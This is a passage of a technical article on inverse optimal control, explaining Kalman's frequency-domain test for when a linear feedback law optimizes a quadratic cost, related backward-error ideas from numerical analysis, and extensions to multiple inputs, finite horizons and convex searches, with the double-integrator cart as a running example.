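# Inverse optimal control: finding the objective that a given controller exactly optimizes

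## The inverse question and the idea of backward error

Inverse optimal control is the problem of finding which objective, if any, a given controller optimizes exactly. A controller (or feedback law) is a rule that gives the action for each state of a system, such as how far to turn a rudder for a given heading error. Ordinary optimal control starts with the objective and finds the controller. Rudolf Kalman, whom economists remember mainly for his filter (Bernhard and Deschamps, *Kalman on dynamics and control*, 2017), posed the inverse problem in 1964 and solved it for linear systems with one control variable.

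Numerical analysts often judge a computed answer by its backward error, which is the distance from the original problem to the nearest problem that the answer solves exactly. A controller can be graded in a similar way, by the distance from the intended objective to an objective recovered from the controller.

### The forward problem

Let the state of a system be a list of numbers, x, and let the actions be another list, u. In a linear system the state changes at the rate

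dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the system moves when nothing acts on it and B describes how the actions push it. A cart of unit mass on a frictionless track is about the smallest interesting case. Its state consists of position and velocity, the action is a force, and the acceleration equals the force. Control engineers call this system the double integrator, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, uses it as a worked example in code.

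A linear feedback law has the form u = −Kx, where K is the gain matrix. For the cart, the force is −k₁ times the position minus k₂ times the velocity, so the controller acts like a spring and a damper.

The usual objective is a quadratic cost,

J = ∫ (x'Qx + u'Ru) dt,

with the integral running from time zero to infinity and the prime denoting a transpose. Q weights departures of the state from zero, and R weights control effort. Q must be positive semidefinite, so that x'Qx is never negative, and R positive definite, so that every nonzero action costs something. The controller that minimizes J is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

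To find it, one solves the algebraic Riccati equation for a symmetric matrix P,

A'P + PA − PBR⁻¹B'P + Q = 0,

and sets K = R⁻¹B'P. The justification is short. Along any trajectory the quantity x'Px changes at the rate x'(A'P + PA)x + 2x'PBu. Substitute the Riccati equation into that expression and the running cost becomes

x'Qx + u'Ru = −d(x'Px)/dt + (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx).

For any control that brings the state to zero in the long run, integrating over time gives a total cost of x₀'Px₀, where x₀ is the starting state, plus the integral of a squared term that is never negative. Choosing u = −Kx makes the squared term zero at every moment, so no other such control can have a lower cost. The excess cost of any other such control is the integral of its squared deviation from −Kx, weighted by R.

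*Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives conditions under which the LQR problem has a unique solution. The pair (A, B) must be stabilizable, which means that any motion the control cannot influence dies out by itself. The pair (Q, A) must be detectable, which means that any motion that does not show up in the cost also dies out by itself.

For the cart, take R = 1 and a diagonal Q, with weight q₁ on squared position and q₂ on squared velocity. The Riccati equation splits into three scalar equations, and solving them gives

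k₁ = √q₁ and k₂ = √(q₂ + 2√q₁).

With q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2 the gain is K = (1, 2), and the cart returns to its mark without oscillating.

### The question turned round

All of this assumes that Q and R are known, but they seldom are. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats their choice as a central question of LQR design. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) described designers who tried one cost after another in a synthesis program until they got a result they judged good. The real criterion was the engineer's judgment, and the cost was just something they adjusted to satisfy it. Obermayer and Muckler suggested that it might be better to take the control law as given and look for the criterion under which it is optimal. They wanted to find the criterion that a person steering a vehicle optimizes, if the person behaves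 optimally, but their data were inconclusive. Kalman's motive, which they quote, was more general: "We might thereby discover general properties shared by all optimal control laws."

In the linear-quadratic setting, K is now the data and (Q, R) the unknown. For the cart, still with R = 1 and a diagonal Q, one inverts the two formulas:

q₁ = k₁² and q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁.

For K = (1, 2), the inverse calculation recovers the weights 1 and 2. K = (1, 1) also brings the cart to rest, though with some overshoot, but its velocity weight is −1. A cost with that weight would reward speed, so it is not an admissible quadratic cost. Adding an off-diagonal entry to Q does not help, because the velocity weight stays at −1 whatever that entry is. K = (1, 1) is therefore a stable and usable controller that optimizes no cost of the standard form. Kalman's theorem gives the general condition that separates such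 controllers from the optimal ones.

A controller can also fit too many costs. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point out that multiplying all the cost matrices by the same positive number leaves the gain unchanged, and that most studies remove this ambiguity by fixing R at the identity matrix. For the cart, adding a modest term in position times velocity to the cost also leaves the best gain unchanged. That product is half the rate of change of position squared, so its integral depends only on where the cart started and is the same for every controller that brings the cart to its mark.

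Obermayer and Muckler warned of a more serious version of this problem. If the loss function can be chosen freely, any control system may count as optimal, even an unstable one. Knowing that a controller optimizes some objective is therefore of little use until we specify which objectives are allowed.

### Backward error

Numerical analysts face a similar situation with arithmetic. The fraction 17/12 is a fair approximation to the square root of 2, too large by about 0.0025. *A random walk through experimental mathematics* (2018) notes that it is also the exact square root of 2 + 1/144. The forward error is the distance from the right answer, 0.0025, and the backward error is the distance from the right problem, 1/144. *What Is Backward Error?* (2020), by the numerical analyst Nick Higham, defines backward error as the smallest change to the data that makes the computed answer exactly right.

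In *Error Analysis Revisited*, Higham credits James Wilkinson with doing more than anyone to establish the method. Hammarling and Higham recount that during the Second World War Wilkinson solved twelve linear equations on a desk machine, working to ten decimals, and saw signs that his answer could have no more than six correct figures. He was puzzled when he put the answer back into the equations and the two sides agreed to all ten decimals.

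Wilkinson found the explanation years later, while computing eigenvalues on the PILOT ACE, an early computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A computed eigenvalue λ and a computed eigenvector v of length one left a small residual r = Av − λv. Rearranging gives (A − rv')v = λv, so the computed pair was exactly right for the matrix A − rv', which differs from A only by a term with the same norm as r. Wilkinson attributed the earliest analysis of this kind to a 1947 paper by von Neumann and Goldstine.

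Two linear equations are enough to show how far apart the two errors can lie. Take

y + z = 2
y + 1.0001z = 2.0001,

whose solution is y = 1, z = 1. Suppose that some procedure returns y = 2, z = 0. Substitution gives 2 on both left-hand sides, so the upper equation holds and the lower one misses by 0.0001. That miss is the residual. The returned answer is the exact solution of a system with 2 in place of 2.0001, a change of about 0.005% to the right-hand side. Yet each unknown is off by a whole unit, a forward error of 100%. The equations describe two nearly parallel lines, and a tiny shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way.

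The condition number measures this sensitivity. *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020), also by Higham, gives the formula for a linear system with matrix A: κ(A) = ‖A‖‖A⁻¹‖, where the bars denote a measure of size. It is the largest factor by which a small relative change in the problem can grow in the answer. With the largest entry as the size of a vector, and the matching measure for matrices, κ is about 40,000 for these two equations. The rule of thumb that ties the pieces together is

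forward error ≲ condition number × backward error.

Here the rule allows an error of 40,000 × 0.00005 = 2, or 200%, and the actual error is 100%. Replacing the lower equation with y − z = 0 reduces κ to 2. The solution is still (1, 1), but a shift of 0.0001 in the right-hand side now moves it only to (1.00005, 0.99995).

The kinds of change allowed to the problem are partly a matter of choice. In the nearly parallel system, one can leave the right-hand side alone and change the coefficient of y in the lower equation from 1 to 1.00005, which again makes (2, 0) exactly right. The backward error is the smallest permitted change that makes the computed answer exact, and sometimes no such change exists. *What Is Backward Error?* gives the example of multiplying a column vector by a row vector. The exact product always has rank one, but rounding usually produces a matrix of higher rank, which is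 not the exact product of any pair of vectors. Similarly, the cart controller K = (1, 1) is not optimal for any admissible cost.

How small a backward error must be depends on how well anyone knew the problem to begin with. Corless and Fillion (2016), in *Backward Error Analysis for Perturbation Methods*, take the equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 and the approximate root 1.16. That number is the exact root of the equation with 0.9403 in place of the constant 1, a change of about 6%. If the constant came from a measurement good to 5%, they would be inclined to accept 1.16, although it falls just outside the range. (The root of the original equation is about 1.167, so the forward error is well under 1%. This problem damps changes in its constant, where the nearly parallel lines magnified them.)

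Any answer to an equation is an exact solution of the equation obtained by subtracting the residual. Corless and Fillion themselves call this trivial. It is informative only when the residual is small compared with the errors already present in the data or the model.

### Guarantees in advance and certificates afterwards

Backward error can be used to guarantee how an algorithm behaves or to check a result. A program is backward stable if, for every input, its output is the exact answer for some nearby input. Zielinski and Hsu (2026), in *Synthesizing Backward Error Bounds, Backward*, built a tool that automatically searches for proofs of this property, so that a user can have the bound before any data arrive. Such a bound is an a priori guarantee about the algorithm. Higham's short introduction *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) distinguishes this kind of stability from properties of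 the problem.

Two backward stable programs run in sequence are not always backward stable as a whole. The second program's output is exact for some input close to the one it received, but the first step, done exactly, might not produce that input from any data near the original.

The alternative is to compute the residual of the finished answer. *Stability and residual*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, proves that for a linear system the relative forward error is at most κ(A) times the relative residual, however the solution was obtained ("no matter how!"). A guarantee of this kind, computed from the finished result, is an a posteriori certificate. It catches blunders as well as rounding errors. Corless and Fillion found that a residual in one of their own examples was too large, and traced the problem to a typing error, 183 for 138. *Floating Point Fault Tolerance with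 Backward Error Assertions*, by Boley, Golub and colleagues, turned the idea into a routine check for errors in programs that solve linear systems.

Each certificate covers only one result, so every run needs its own, but the certificate can be sharper than a general bound. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) contrasts a priori bounds, which assume the worst case and ignore the particular data, with a posteriori estimates, which use the data at hand. Neither kind removes the difficulty of a badly conditioned problem. When the matrix is ill-conditioned, as it is for the nearly parallel lines, a small residual need not mean a small error, as *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) warns.

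Inverse optimal control fits this scheme if one treats the intended cost as the problem and the gain as the computed answer. A cost that the gain exactly optimizes is then the nearby problem, provided it lies near the intended cost, and the distance between the two costs is a backward error. Suppose the cart's designer intended the weights 1 and 2, for which the best gain is (1, 2), but tuning produced (1.1, 2.1). The inverse formulas return weights of 1.21 and 2.21, so the gain is exactly optimal for a cost with 21% too much weight on position and about 10% too much on velocity. The designer can then ask whether anyone knew the intended weights more precisely than that, regardless of how the tuning worked. Because a gain fixes the action in every state, one certificate holds for every starting point in the model. If the recovered cost had been far from the intended one, however, it would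 have been a reverse-engineered problem of the trivial sort. The controller would still have optimized it exactly, but that would not have been evidence that the controller does its job.

A trained AI policy is also a finished controller, and there is usually no proof before training of which objective it will optimize. A certificate computed afterwards is therefore attractive, but it is much less clear whether one can be obtained, since even a single linear feedback loop may not be optimal for any admissible cost function.

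## Testing a single-input controller: Kalman's 1964 theorem

Kalman presented his solution at a control conference in Minneapolis in June 1963 and published it the following March as *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* Bellman and Kalaba (1963) also worked on this kind of question in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. They took an optimal policy and the constraints of a problem as given, and looked for the criterion functions that lead to that policy. Their ten-page memorandum solves some simple cases. Kalman considered only linear plants (the systems being controlled) with one control input, and found a complete test for them.

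### What Kalman assumed

Obermayer and Muckler list Kalman's assumptions. The plant obeys linear differential equations with constant coefficients, the feedback law is linear and constant, and the controller can measure every state variable directly. There is one control variable, so u is a single number and the gain K is a single row. The cost is the quadratic one from the previous section, with a constant Q, the weight on u² fixed at 1, and no cross term 2x'Su linking state and control. Excluding the cross term reduces the set of controllers that count as optimal.

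Kalman called these assumptions highly restrictive. Measuring the full state matters because the controller can then choose the best action from the present state alone. If some variables are hidden, the controller must estimate them from past measurements, and the estimator becomes part of the controller.

The theorem also requires the plant to be controllable, meaning that an input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Two identical subsystems that receive the same input fail this condition, because no input can affect the difference between them. Bernhard and Deschamps give Kalman's test, which says that a plant whose state has n entries is controllable if and only if the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B have rank n. For the cart of the previous section, these columns are (0, 1)' and (1, 0)', so the cart is controllable.

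The feedback law must also be observable, meaning that the control signal can stay at zero only if the state is zero throughout. The same kind of rank test applies to the rows K, KA and so on. For the cart, the rows are (k₁, k₂) and (0, k₁), which are independent as long as k₁ is not zero. A law with k₁ = 0 is a pure damper and exerts no force on a cart at rest away from the origin.

Kalman hoped to find properties common to all optimal control laws, and in 1963 engineers still expressed most of the properties they cared about in terms of frequency. Bernhard and Deschamps recount that before 1960 control theory dealt mainly with systems that had one input and one output, which engineers analysed by their response to sinusoids. Kalman's 1960 papers replaced that description with the state vector and optimization over time. A frequency condition for optimality would connect the two approaches.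 Brockett (1977), in *Optimal Linear Systems with Polynomial Performance Measures*, recalled that the result drew considerable attention for this reason and because it confirmed engineering practice to some extent.

### The return difference identity

Suppose we cut the feedback loop at the point where the control enters the plant, and feed in a sinusoid of unit amplitude and frequency ω. Complex numbers can record both the size and the timing of the response. In that notation the state responds with amplitudes

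z = (iωI − A)⁻¹B,

where I is the identity matrix. The controller multiplies the state by −K, so the signal that arrives back at the cut is −L(iω), with

L(s) = K(sI − A)⁻¹B.

We put in 1 and got back −L, and the difference between the two is 1 + L. This is the return difference.

For an optimal gain, the return difference has a simple relation to the cost. With R = 1 the Riccati equation is A'P + PA − PBB'P + Q = 0, and the gain is K = B'P. Since PB = K', we can write the equation as

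−A'P − PA + K'K = Q.

Now subtract sP and add it back, where s is any complex number:

(−sI − A')P + P(sI − A) + K'K = Q.

Multiply on the left by B'(−sI − A')⁻¹ and on the right by (sI − A)⁻¹B. In the leading term the left-hand inverse cancels, leaving B'P(sI − A)⁻¹B, which is L(s). In the middle term the right-hand inverse cancels, leaving B'(−sI − A')⁻¹K', which is L(−s), because a single number equals its own transpose. The last term on the left becomes L(−s)L(s). Together these give

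L(s) + L(−s) + L(−s)L(s) = B'(−sI − A')⁻¹Q(sI − A)⁻¹B.

Adding 1 to both sides lets us factor the left side as (1 + L(−s))(1 + L(s)). Finally set s = iω. All the matrices are real, so L(−iω) is the complex conjugate of L(iω), and the result is

|1 + L(iω)|² = 1 + z*Qz,

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. This is the return difference identity.

The last term, z*Qz, is the average state cost divided by the average control cost when a sinusoidal control of frequency ω drives the plant. The return difference is therefore large at frequencies where the designer weights the state heavily, and its magnitude is close to 1 where the state cost is negligible.

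### The theorem

Kalman's theorem, in the form that Anderson and Moore (1971), in *Linear Optimal Control*, prove, is this. Let the plant be controllable, and let u = −Kx be an observable law that makes the closed loop stable. Then the law is optimal for some admissible Q if and only if

|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 for every real frequency ω.

One direction of the theorem follows from the identity. Since Q is positive semidefinite, z*Qz cannot be negative, so the return difference of an optimal law cannot fall below 1. The Nyquist plot, which is the curve L(iω) traces in the complex plane as ω varies, therefore stays out of the disc of radius 1 around −1. Stability margins follow from this.

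The other direction takes more work, because we have to produce a cost. Let ψ(s) = det(sI − A), whose roots describe how the plant moves on its own, and let p(s) = det(sI − A + BK), whose roots describe how it moves under feedback. For a single control the return difference is the ratio of these polynomials, p(s)/ψ(s), and so the inequality becomes

|p(iω)|² − |ψ(iω)|² ≥ 0.

The left side is a polynomial in ω² that is never negative. Any such polynomial can be written as |m(iω)|², where m is a real polynomial with no roots in the right half of the complex plane. The leading terms of p and ψ cancel, so m has a lower degree than ψ.

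Because the system is controllable, we can choose state coordinates in which (sI − A)⁻¹B is the column vector with entries 1, s, s², …, sⁿ⁻¹, divided by ψ(s). Let d be the vector of coefficients of m, and let Q = dd'. The state cost is then the single square (d'x)², so Q is admissible, and K and Q satisfy the return difference identity.

So far the identity is only a consequence of optimality, so it remains to show that K is optimal for this Q. Let K̂ be the optimal gain, with closed-loop polynomial p̂. The identity also holds for K̂, and its right side depends only on the plant and Q. Hence |p̂(iω)| = |p(iω)| at every frequency, so p̂(s)p̂(−s) and p(s)p(−s) are the same polynomial. Its roots come in mirror pairs, one on each side of the imaginary axis. Both closed loops are stable, so p and p̂ both have exactly the left-hand roots as their roots and are therefore equal. In the coordinates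 chosen above, the coefficients of the closed-loop polynomial determine the gain, so K̂ = K.

The proof uses stability twice, and the theorem fails without it. For the cart, the gains (1, 2) and (1, −2) produce a return difference of the same size at every frequency, and both satisfy the inequality. But the gain (1, −2) pushes the cart in the direction it is already moving, and the closed loop is unstable.

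Anderson and Moore use observability to show that the optimal gain for the constructed Q stabilizes the plant, and then give an exercise that removes the condition. Controllability is harder to drop, because if the control cannot influence some part of the state, the gains on that part do not appear in L and the frequency test cannot check them.

The inequality covers infinitely many frequencies, but checking it takes only a finite calculation. It amounts to determining whether a polynomial in ω² is ever negative. Anderson and Moore point to Sturm's theorem and the Routh test, classical procedures that do this with simple operations on the coefficients.

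### What the inequality means for a designer

Engineers had an independent reason to want a large return difference. Suppose a component ages and the plant's response at some frequency changes by 1%. The whole system's response would also change by 1% without feedback, but with feedback it changes by 1/|1 + L| percent, to a first approximation. Kalman's inequality therefore means that feedback never magnifies the effect of a small variation at any frequency. Anderson and Moore note that designers had tried for many years to satisfy this inequality, or some variant of it, by classical methods.

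The equivalence concerns only the plant's input. Perkins and Cruz (1963), in *The Parameter Variation Problem in State Feedback Control Systems*, pointed out that Kalman's return difference belongs to a loop opened at that input, so it measures how component changes affect the signal that reaches the plant. Users usually care about the plant's outputs, and it was not clear that an optimal law protects those too. Perkins and Cruz compared a feedback controller with an open-loop controller that behaves the same when nothing has changed, and scored both by the squared error in the whole state, summed over time. For single-input plants and small changes, they proved that a feedback design is optimal for some quadratic cost if it satisfies their frequency condition for doing better than open loop. They did not prove the converse. Anderson and Moore later showed that optimal feedback does protect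 every state variable against certain small changes, such as a slight change in the amplification of the whole loop.

A controller that passes Kalman's test may perform well or very poorly after a large change in the plant. Anderson and Moore reproduce an example by Kreindler, in which two control laws steer the pitch of a high-performance aircraft. Both are optimal at the flight condition they were designed for, with different choices of Q, so both pass the test there. When they were used without adjustment at a much lower dynamic pressure, one gave an acceptable response and the other a very poor one.

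### The cart

A sinusoidal force of unit amplitude moves the cart with position amplitude −1/ω² and velocity amplitude 1/(iω), so

L(iω) = −k₁/ω² + k₂/(iω).

Squaring the size of 1 + L gives

|1 + L(iω)|² = (1 − k₁/ω²)² + k₂²/ω² = 1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴.

If k₂² is at least 2k₁, both of the added terms are nonnegative and the inequality holds everywhere. If k₂² is smaller than that, the term in 1/ω² is negative and outweighs the other at high frequencies, so the inequality fails. For a stable law the test is therefore

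k₂² ≥ 2k₁.

In engineering terms, the test requires a damping ratio, k₂/(2√k₁), of at least 1/√2, or about 0.707. A ratio of 1 is just enough to keep the cart from oscillating. Brockett derives the same threshold, and Anderson and Moore set it as an exercise.

The identity also gives the cost. Write q₁₁ for the weight on squared position, q₂₂ for the weight on squared velocity and q₁₂ for the off-diagonal entry of Q. The right side of the identity is then 1 + q₂₂/ω² + q₁₁/ω⁴, and comparing coefficients gives

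q₁₁ = k₁² and q₂₂ = k₂² − 2k₁.

These agree with the earlier formulas from the Riccati equation. The off-diagonal entry disappears because, under a sinusoidal force, the cart's velocity is a quarter of a cycle out of phase with its position, so their product averages to zero.

K = (1, 2) passes, with weights of 1 and 2 and a damping ratio of 1. K = (1, 1) has a velocity weight of −1 and a damping ratio of 0.5, so it fails. Its return difference is below 1 at every frequency above ω = 1 and reaches a minimum of about 0.87 at ω = √2. At that frequency, a 1% change in the plant changes the closed-loop response by about 1.15%, compared with 1% under open-loop control.

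This defect is mild. A cart released from rest under K = (1, 1) overshoots its target by about 16% of its starting distance. Raising the velocity gain to √2, the smallest value that passes the test, reduces the overshoot to about 4%. Many engineers would accept either controller.

### How ordinary controllers fail

Even with a single state, a stabilizing controller can fail to be optimal. Obermayer and Muckler work out the case dx/dt = −ax + u with the law u = −Kx, and recover the weight K(K + 2a) on the squared state. If a is positive, the plant is stable without control, and every positive gain is optimal for some cost. If a = −1, the plant is unstable without control, and any gain above 1 stabilizes it. But the recovered weight is negative for gains between 1 and 2, so a gain of 1.5 stabilizes the plant without being optimal for any admissible cost.

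The inequality |p(iω)| ≥ |ψ(iω)| shows which sets of closed-loop roots an optimal law can produce. For the cart, any two negative real roots −a and −b satisfy it, because k₂² − 2k₁ = a² + b², which is never negative. For plants in general, Anderson and Moore show that if a chosen set of roots fails and one of them is real, moving that root far enough to the left makes the law optimal. They advise caution, because a root far to the left needs large gains, which can demand more control than the actuator can deliver.

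Early attempts to apply the inverse calculation to people also produced negative weights. Obermayer and Muckler took published models of human operators tracking a signal and worked backwards to the objectives. In all eight cases from one set of data, the weight on the third state variable was negative. One explanation they considered was that the fitted models had people responding to only some of the system's variables. When they added a moderate response to the missing variable in one case, the weight was no longer negative.

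Another limitation of their procedure makes the negative weights weaker evidence than they look. They set every off-diagonal entry of Q to zero to have as many equations as unknowns. This does not affect the diagonal weights for the cart, which are the same whatever q₁₂ is, but with three states it can make the procedure reject an optimal law.

Take a plant in which the control sets the rate of change of acceleration, so that the state is position, velocity and acceleration, and let K = (1, 1.5, 2). The closed loop is stable, and

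|p(iω)|² − |ψ(iω)|² = 1 − 1.75ω² + ω⁴,

which is positive at every frequency. The law therefore passes Kalman's test. If Q has to be diagonal, however, the only weights that fit are 1, −1.75 and 1, and the velocity weight is inadmissible. Setting the velocity weight to zero and the off-diagonal entry between position and acceleration to 7/8 gives an admissible Q for the same law. The replacement works because position times acceleration, integrated over time, equals minus the integral of squared velocity, apart from a term fixed by the starting state. A negative entry in a recovered diagonal Q is thus not enough to show that a controller is suboptimal. The frequency test, which makes no assumption about the off-diagonal entries, decides the matter.

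### One controller, many costs

A control law that passes the test is usually optimal for more than one cost function, because the off-diagonal entries of Q can vary. For the cart, q₁₂ can take any value that keeps Q positive semidefinite, which requires q₁₂² ≤ q₁₁q₂₂. The gain K = (1, 2) is therefore optimal for every q₁₂ between −√2 and √2.

The construction in the theorem's proof gives one end of this range. Here |p(iω)|² − |ψ(iω)|² = 1 + 2ω² = |1 + √2·iω|², so m(s) = 1 + √2·s and the state cost is (position + √2·velocity)². At the other end, the state cost is (position − √2·velocity)². Anderson and Moore ask their readers to show that, in general, only finitely many costs built from a single square fit a given control law, but infinitely many fit if Q may have any rank.

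All these costs lead to identical behaviour from every starting point, so observing the cart cannot distinguish them. However, the minimum cost differs from one to another. For a cart that starts at rest, one unit from its mark, the minimum cost under K = (1, 2) is 2 − q₁₂, which runs from about 0.59 to about 3.41 across the admissible range. Using a recovered cost to measure how bad a starting state is therefore gives an answer that depends on an arbitrary choice among these costs.

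Dropping the requirement that the state cost be nonnegative makes the ambiguity much worse. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, reviews an example by Suga, who studied the same plant with the gain (1, √3). Suga found the weights that the formulas above give, 1 on squared position and 1 on squared velocity, but also allowed the product of position and velocity to have any real coefficient. He found other costs with extra terms, such as velocity times a higher power of position. Each of these terms, like the product of position and velocity, is the rate of change of some function of the state, so it does not affect the best gain. Most of these costs reward the cart for being in certain states, and Yokoyama judged such examples unrealistic. If the state cost must be nonnegative, the coefficient of position times velocity must lie between −2 and 2.

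The same requirement rules out higher powers. Yokoyama proved that if the plant is linear and controllable, the law is linear, the penalty on control is quadratic and the state cost is a nonnegative polynomial, then the state cost must be quadratic. For the cart, a term such as squared position times velocity eventually outgrows the quadratic terms and makes the cost negative. A search for the objectives behind a linear law therefore needs to consider only the quadratic ones among polynomial costs of this kind.

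## Computing every cost that fits, and choosing which costs to allow

With one control, we can set R to 1 by rescaling the whole cost. With several controls, R is a matrix that sets how heavily each control is penalized relative to the others. Rescaling the cost doesn't determine these relative weights, so the inverse problem has to recover R as well as Q.

### Several controls

Brian Anderson extended Kalman's frequency test to this case, as Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, recount. Cut the feedback loop at all m inputs at once, so that L(s) = K(sI − A)⁻¹B becomes an m × m matrix. The algebra that gave the return difference identity for one control now gives

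(I + L(iω))\*R(I + L(iω)) = R + Z\*QZ, where Z = (iωI − A)⁻¹B.

For an optimal law, the left side minus R must therefore be positive semidefinite at every frequency. This means that for any combination v of sinusoids injected at the inputs, the signal (I + L)v must be at least as large as v, with size measured by R. Conversely, if the plant is controllable, the law stabilizes it, and the inequality holds for some positive definite R, then an admissible Q exists for that R.

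At high frequencies the inequality can hold only if RKB is symmetric, which is automatic when there is only one control because RKB is then a scalar. At these frequencies L is close to KB/(iω), and the largest term in the difference is (RKB − (RKB)')/(iω). The nonzero eigenvalues of this term come in pairs of opposite sign, so unless the term is zero, it makes the difference negative in some direction.

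If we directly control the velocity of a point in the plane, then dx/dt = u, so A = 0 and B = I. Suppose K has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). With R = I, the matrix RKB equals K, which is not symmetric, so no Q works. But if R has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), then RK has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 3), and the matching Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), which is positive definite. The controller is therefore optimal, but fixing R at the identity for convenience would have led us to reject it.

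### Building R, P and Q from the gain

Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler found the algebraic conditions in 1973. They worked from the formula for the optimal gain, K = R⁻¹B'P, written as

B'P = RK.

Cao and colleagues restate their result using the sign convention u = −Kx. A positive definite R and a positive semidefinite P satisfying this equation exist if and only if KB has m linearly independent real eigenvectors, only nonnegative eigenvalues, and the same rank as K.

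Multiplying K = R⁻¹B'P on the right by B gives KB = R⁻¹(B'PB). In control coordinates that turn R into the identity, KB is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which gives the condition on its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The rank condition excludes laws such as K = (1, 0) for the cart, which acts as a spring with no damper. There KB = 0, so the diagonal entry of P for velocity would be zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros along that whole row, and K is a multiple of that row, so K would also be zero.

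When the conditions hold, one can write down every solution.

1. Put the eigenvectors of KB in the columns of a matrix V. If the eigenvalues are all different, the possible choices are R = (V⁻¹)'DV⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix with positive entries. Repeated eigenvalues allow more choices.
2. Set P = K'R(RKB)†RK + Y. The dagger denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse when there is one, and Y is any positive semidefinite matrix with B'Y = 0.
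3. Read Q off the Riccati equation: Q = K'RK − A'P − PA.

For the triangular gain above, step 1 produces matrices R with rows (d₁, −d₁) and (−d₁, d₁ + d₂). Setting d₁ = d₂ = 1 gives the R used there. Fixing the overall scale still leaves one free number, so even R is not unique.

These steps don't guarantee that Q is nonnegative. The cart with K = (1, 1) satisfies all the conditions, because KB = 1. With R = 1, step 2 gives P the rows (1 + y, 1) and (1, 1), where y is any nonnegative number, and step 3 gives Q the rows (1, −y) and (−y, −1). The velocity weight is −1 for every y, as Kalman's test already implied. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of the 1973 conditions. Those conditions guarantee that an R and a P exist, but one still has to search the remaining choices of R and Y for an admissible Q.

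### A spiral that fits no cost

Some stabilizing laws fail before Q is considered. One example, again for the plant dx/dt = u, is the gain K with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The closed loop has roots −1 ± i, so the state spirals into the origin, with its distance shrinking like e⁻ᵗ as it turns one radian per unit of time.

Since B = I, KB = K, which has eigenvalues 1 ± i. These are not real, so no R and P exist. A direct calculation confirms this. If R has rows (a, b) and (b, c), the off-diagonal entries of RK are a + b and b − c, so RK is symmetric only if a = −c. But a positive definite R needs both a and c to be positive.

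A cost without a cross term leads to the control u = −R⁻¹Px, which is the direction of steepest descent on the quadratic bowl x'Px when R defines the length of u. A path of steepest descent may curve, but it never circles the bottom of the bowl, so a gain that produces any steady rotation fits no such cost. For example, the gain with rows (1, 0.01) and (−0.01, 1) has complex eigenvalues and therefore fits none, although its paths are almost straight and the gain I, which differs from it by only 0.01 in two entries, is optimal for such a cost.

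### A convex search

The Riccati equation contains the product PBR⁻¹B'P, which makes it awkward to solve for P and R together. In the inverse problem K is known, and B'P = RK turns that product into K'RK. The requirements become

A'P + PA − K'RK + Q = 0 and B'P = RK,

with P and Q positive semidefinite and R positive definite. The unknown matrices now enter only linearly. Conditions of this type are linear matrix inequalities, and since the 1990s control theorists have used them to solve the inverse problem by computer.

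The solutions form a convex set, because the average of any two solutions is also a solution. Standard semidefinite programming software can therefore search the set without getting stuck at a merely local optimum, and if no solution exists, it can usually prove that. We can replace the requirement that R be positive definite with the requirement that R − I be positive semidefinite, because we may multiply the whole cost by any positive number. We can also require (Q, A) to be detectable by adding an unknown matrix P₁ that must be positive definite and make A'P₁ + P₁A − Q negative definite.

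Because the set of costs is convex, we can also search it for particular members. For the cart with K = (1, 2) and R = 1, minimizing and then maximizing the off-diagonal weight gives −√2 and √2, the ends of the range we found by hand in the previous section. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) describes a method by Priess and colleagues for when the gain is uncertain. It estimates K from noisy behavior and then solves for Q and R in much the same way.

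### Finite horizons

So far the integral has run to infinity. If it stops at a time T, the cost usually includes a terminal term x(T)'Fx(T), and the optimal gain K(t) changes as t approaches T. The matrix P also varies with time, following the Riccati differential equation with terminal condition P(T) = F.

A time-varying gain K(t) constrains the cost much more than a constant gain does, so a matching cost is less likely to exist but more likely to be unique if it does. Applying the 1973 conditions at each instant can give a Q that changes over time, but the cost requires a constant Q. Li and colleagues gave what they describe as the first complete test for this case, with R fixed at the identity. They write P(t) as the part determined by K(t) plus an unknown Y(t) with B'Y(t) = 0, which makes the Riccati equation linear in Y. Repeatedly differentiating B'Y(t) = 0 gives linear equations for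 the entries of Q. A cost exists if a single Q satisfies these equations throughout the interval and both Q and F are positive semidefinite.

For the cart on an infinite horizon, we can add 2c × position × velocity to the running cost without changing the best gain. On a finite horizon, the integral of this term is c times the final squared position minus c times the initial one. The controller can influence the final position, so the best gain stays the same only if we also subtract c from the terminal weight on squared position. A change in Q can therefore be offset by a change in F, but fixing either one determines the other. Cao and colleagues prove this for every controllable plant when R is known. If the control cannot influence part of the state, the fit may leave some of the weights on that part undetermined.

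Cao and colleagues also recover R. When Q and F are known, R is unique if and only if the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the whole interval. This requires B to have full column rank, which rules out redundant actuators such as two motors that push in the same way. At the final time T, P equals F, so RK(T) = B'F. If F is positive definite and B has full column rank, the final gain K(T) alone determines R.

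For a discrete-time plant with R = I and no terminal cost, Zhang and colleagues show that the sequence of gains determines Q uniquely. They assume that the plant is controllable, A is invertible, B has full column rank, and the trajectory contains at least n + 2 states, where n is the state dimension. The proof works backward from the end. The last control affects only the final state, which has no cost, so its gain is zero. The gain before it depends on Q only through B'Q, and the one before that also depends on B'A'Q. After enough steps, controllability ensures that the gains determine all of Q.

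### Discrete time

A controller that acts only at sampling instants can be optimal in continuous time and not in discrete time, or the reverse. Write x₊ = Ax + Bu for the state one step later. Without a cross term the optimal gain now satisfies

(R + B'PB)K = B'PA,

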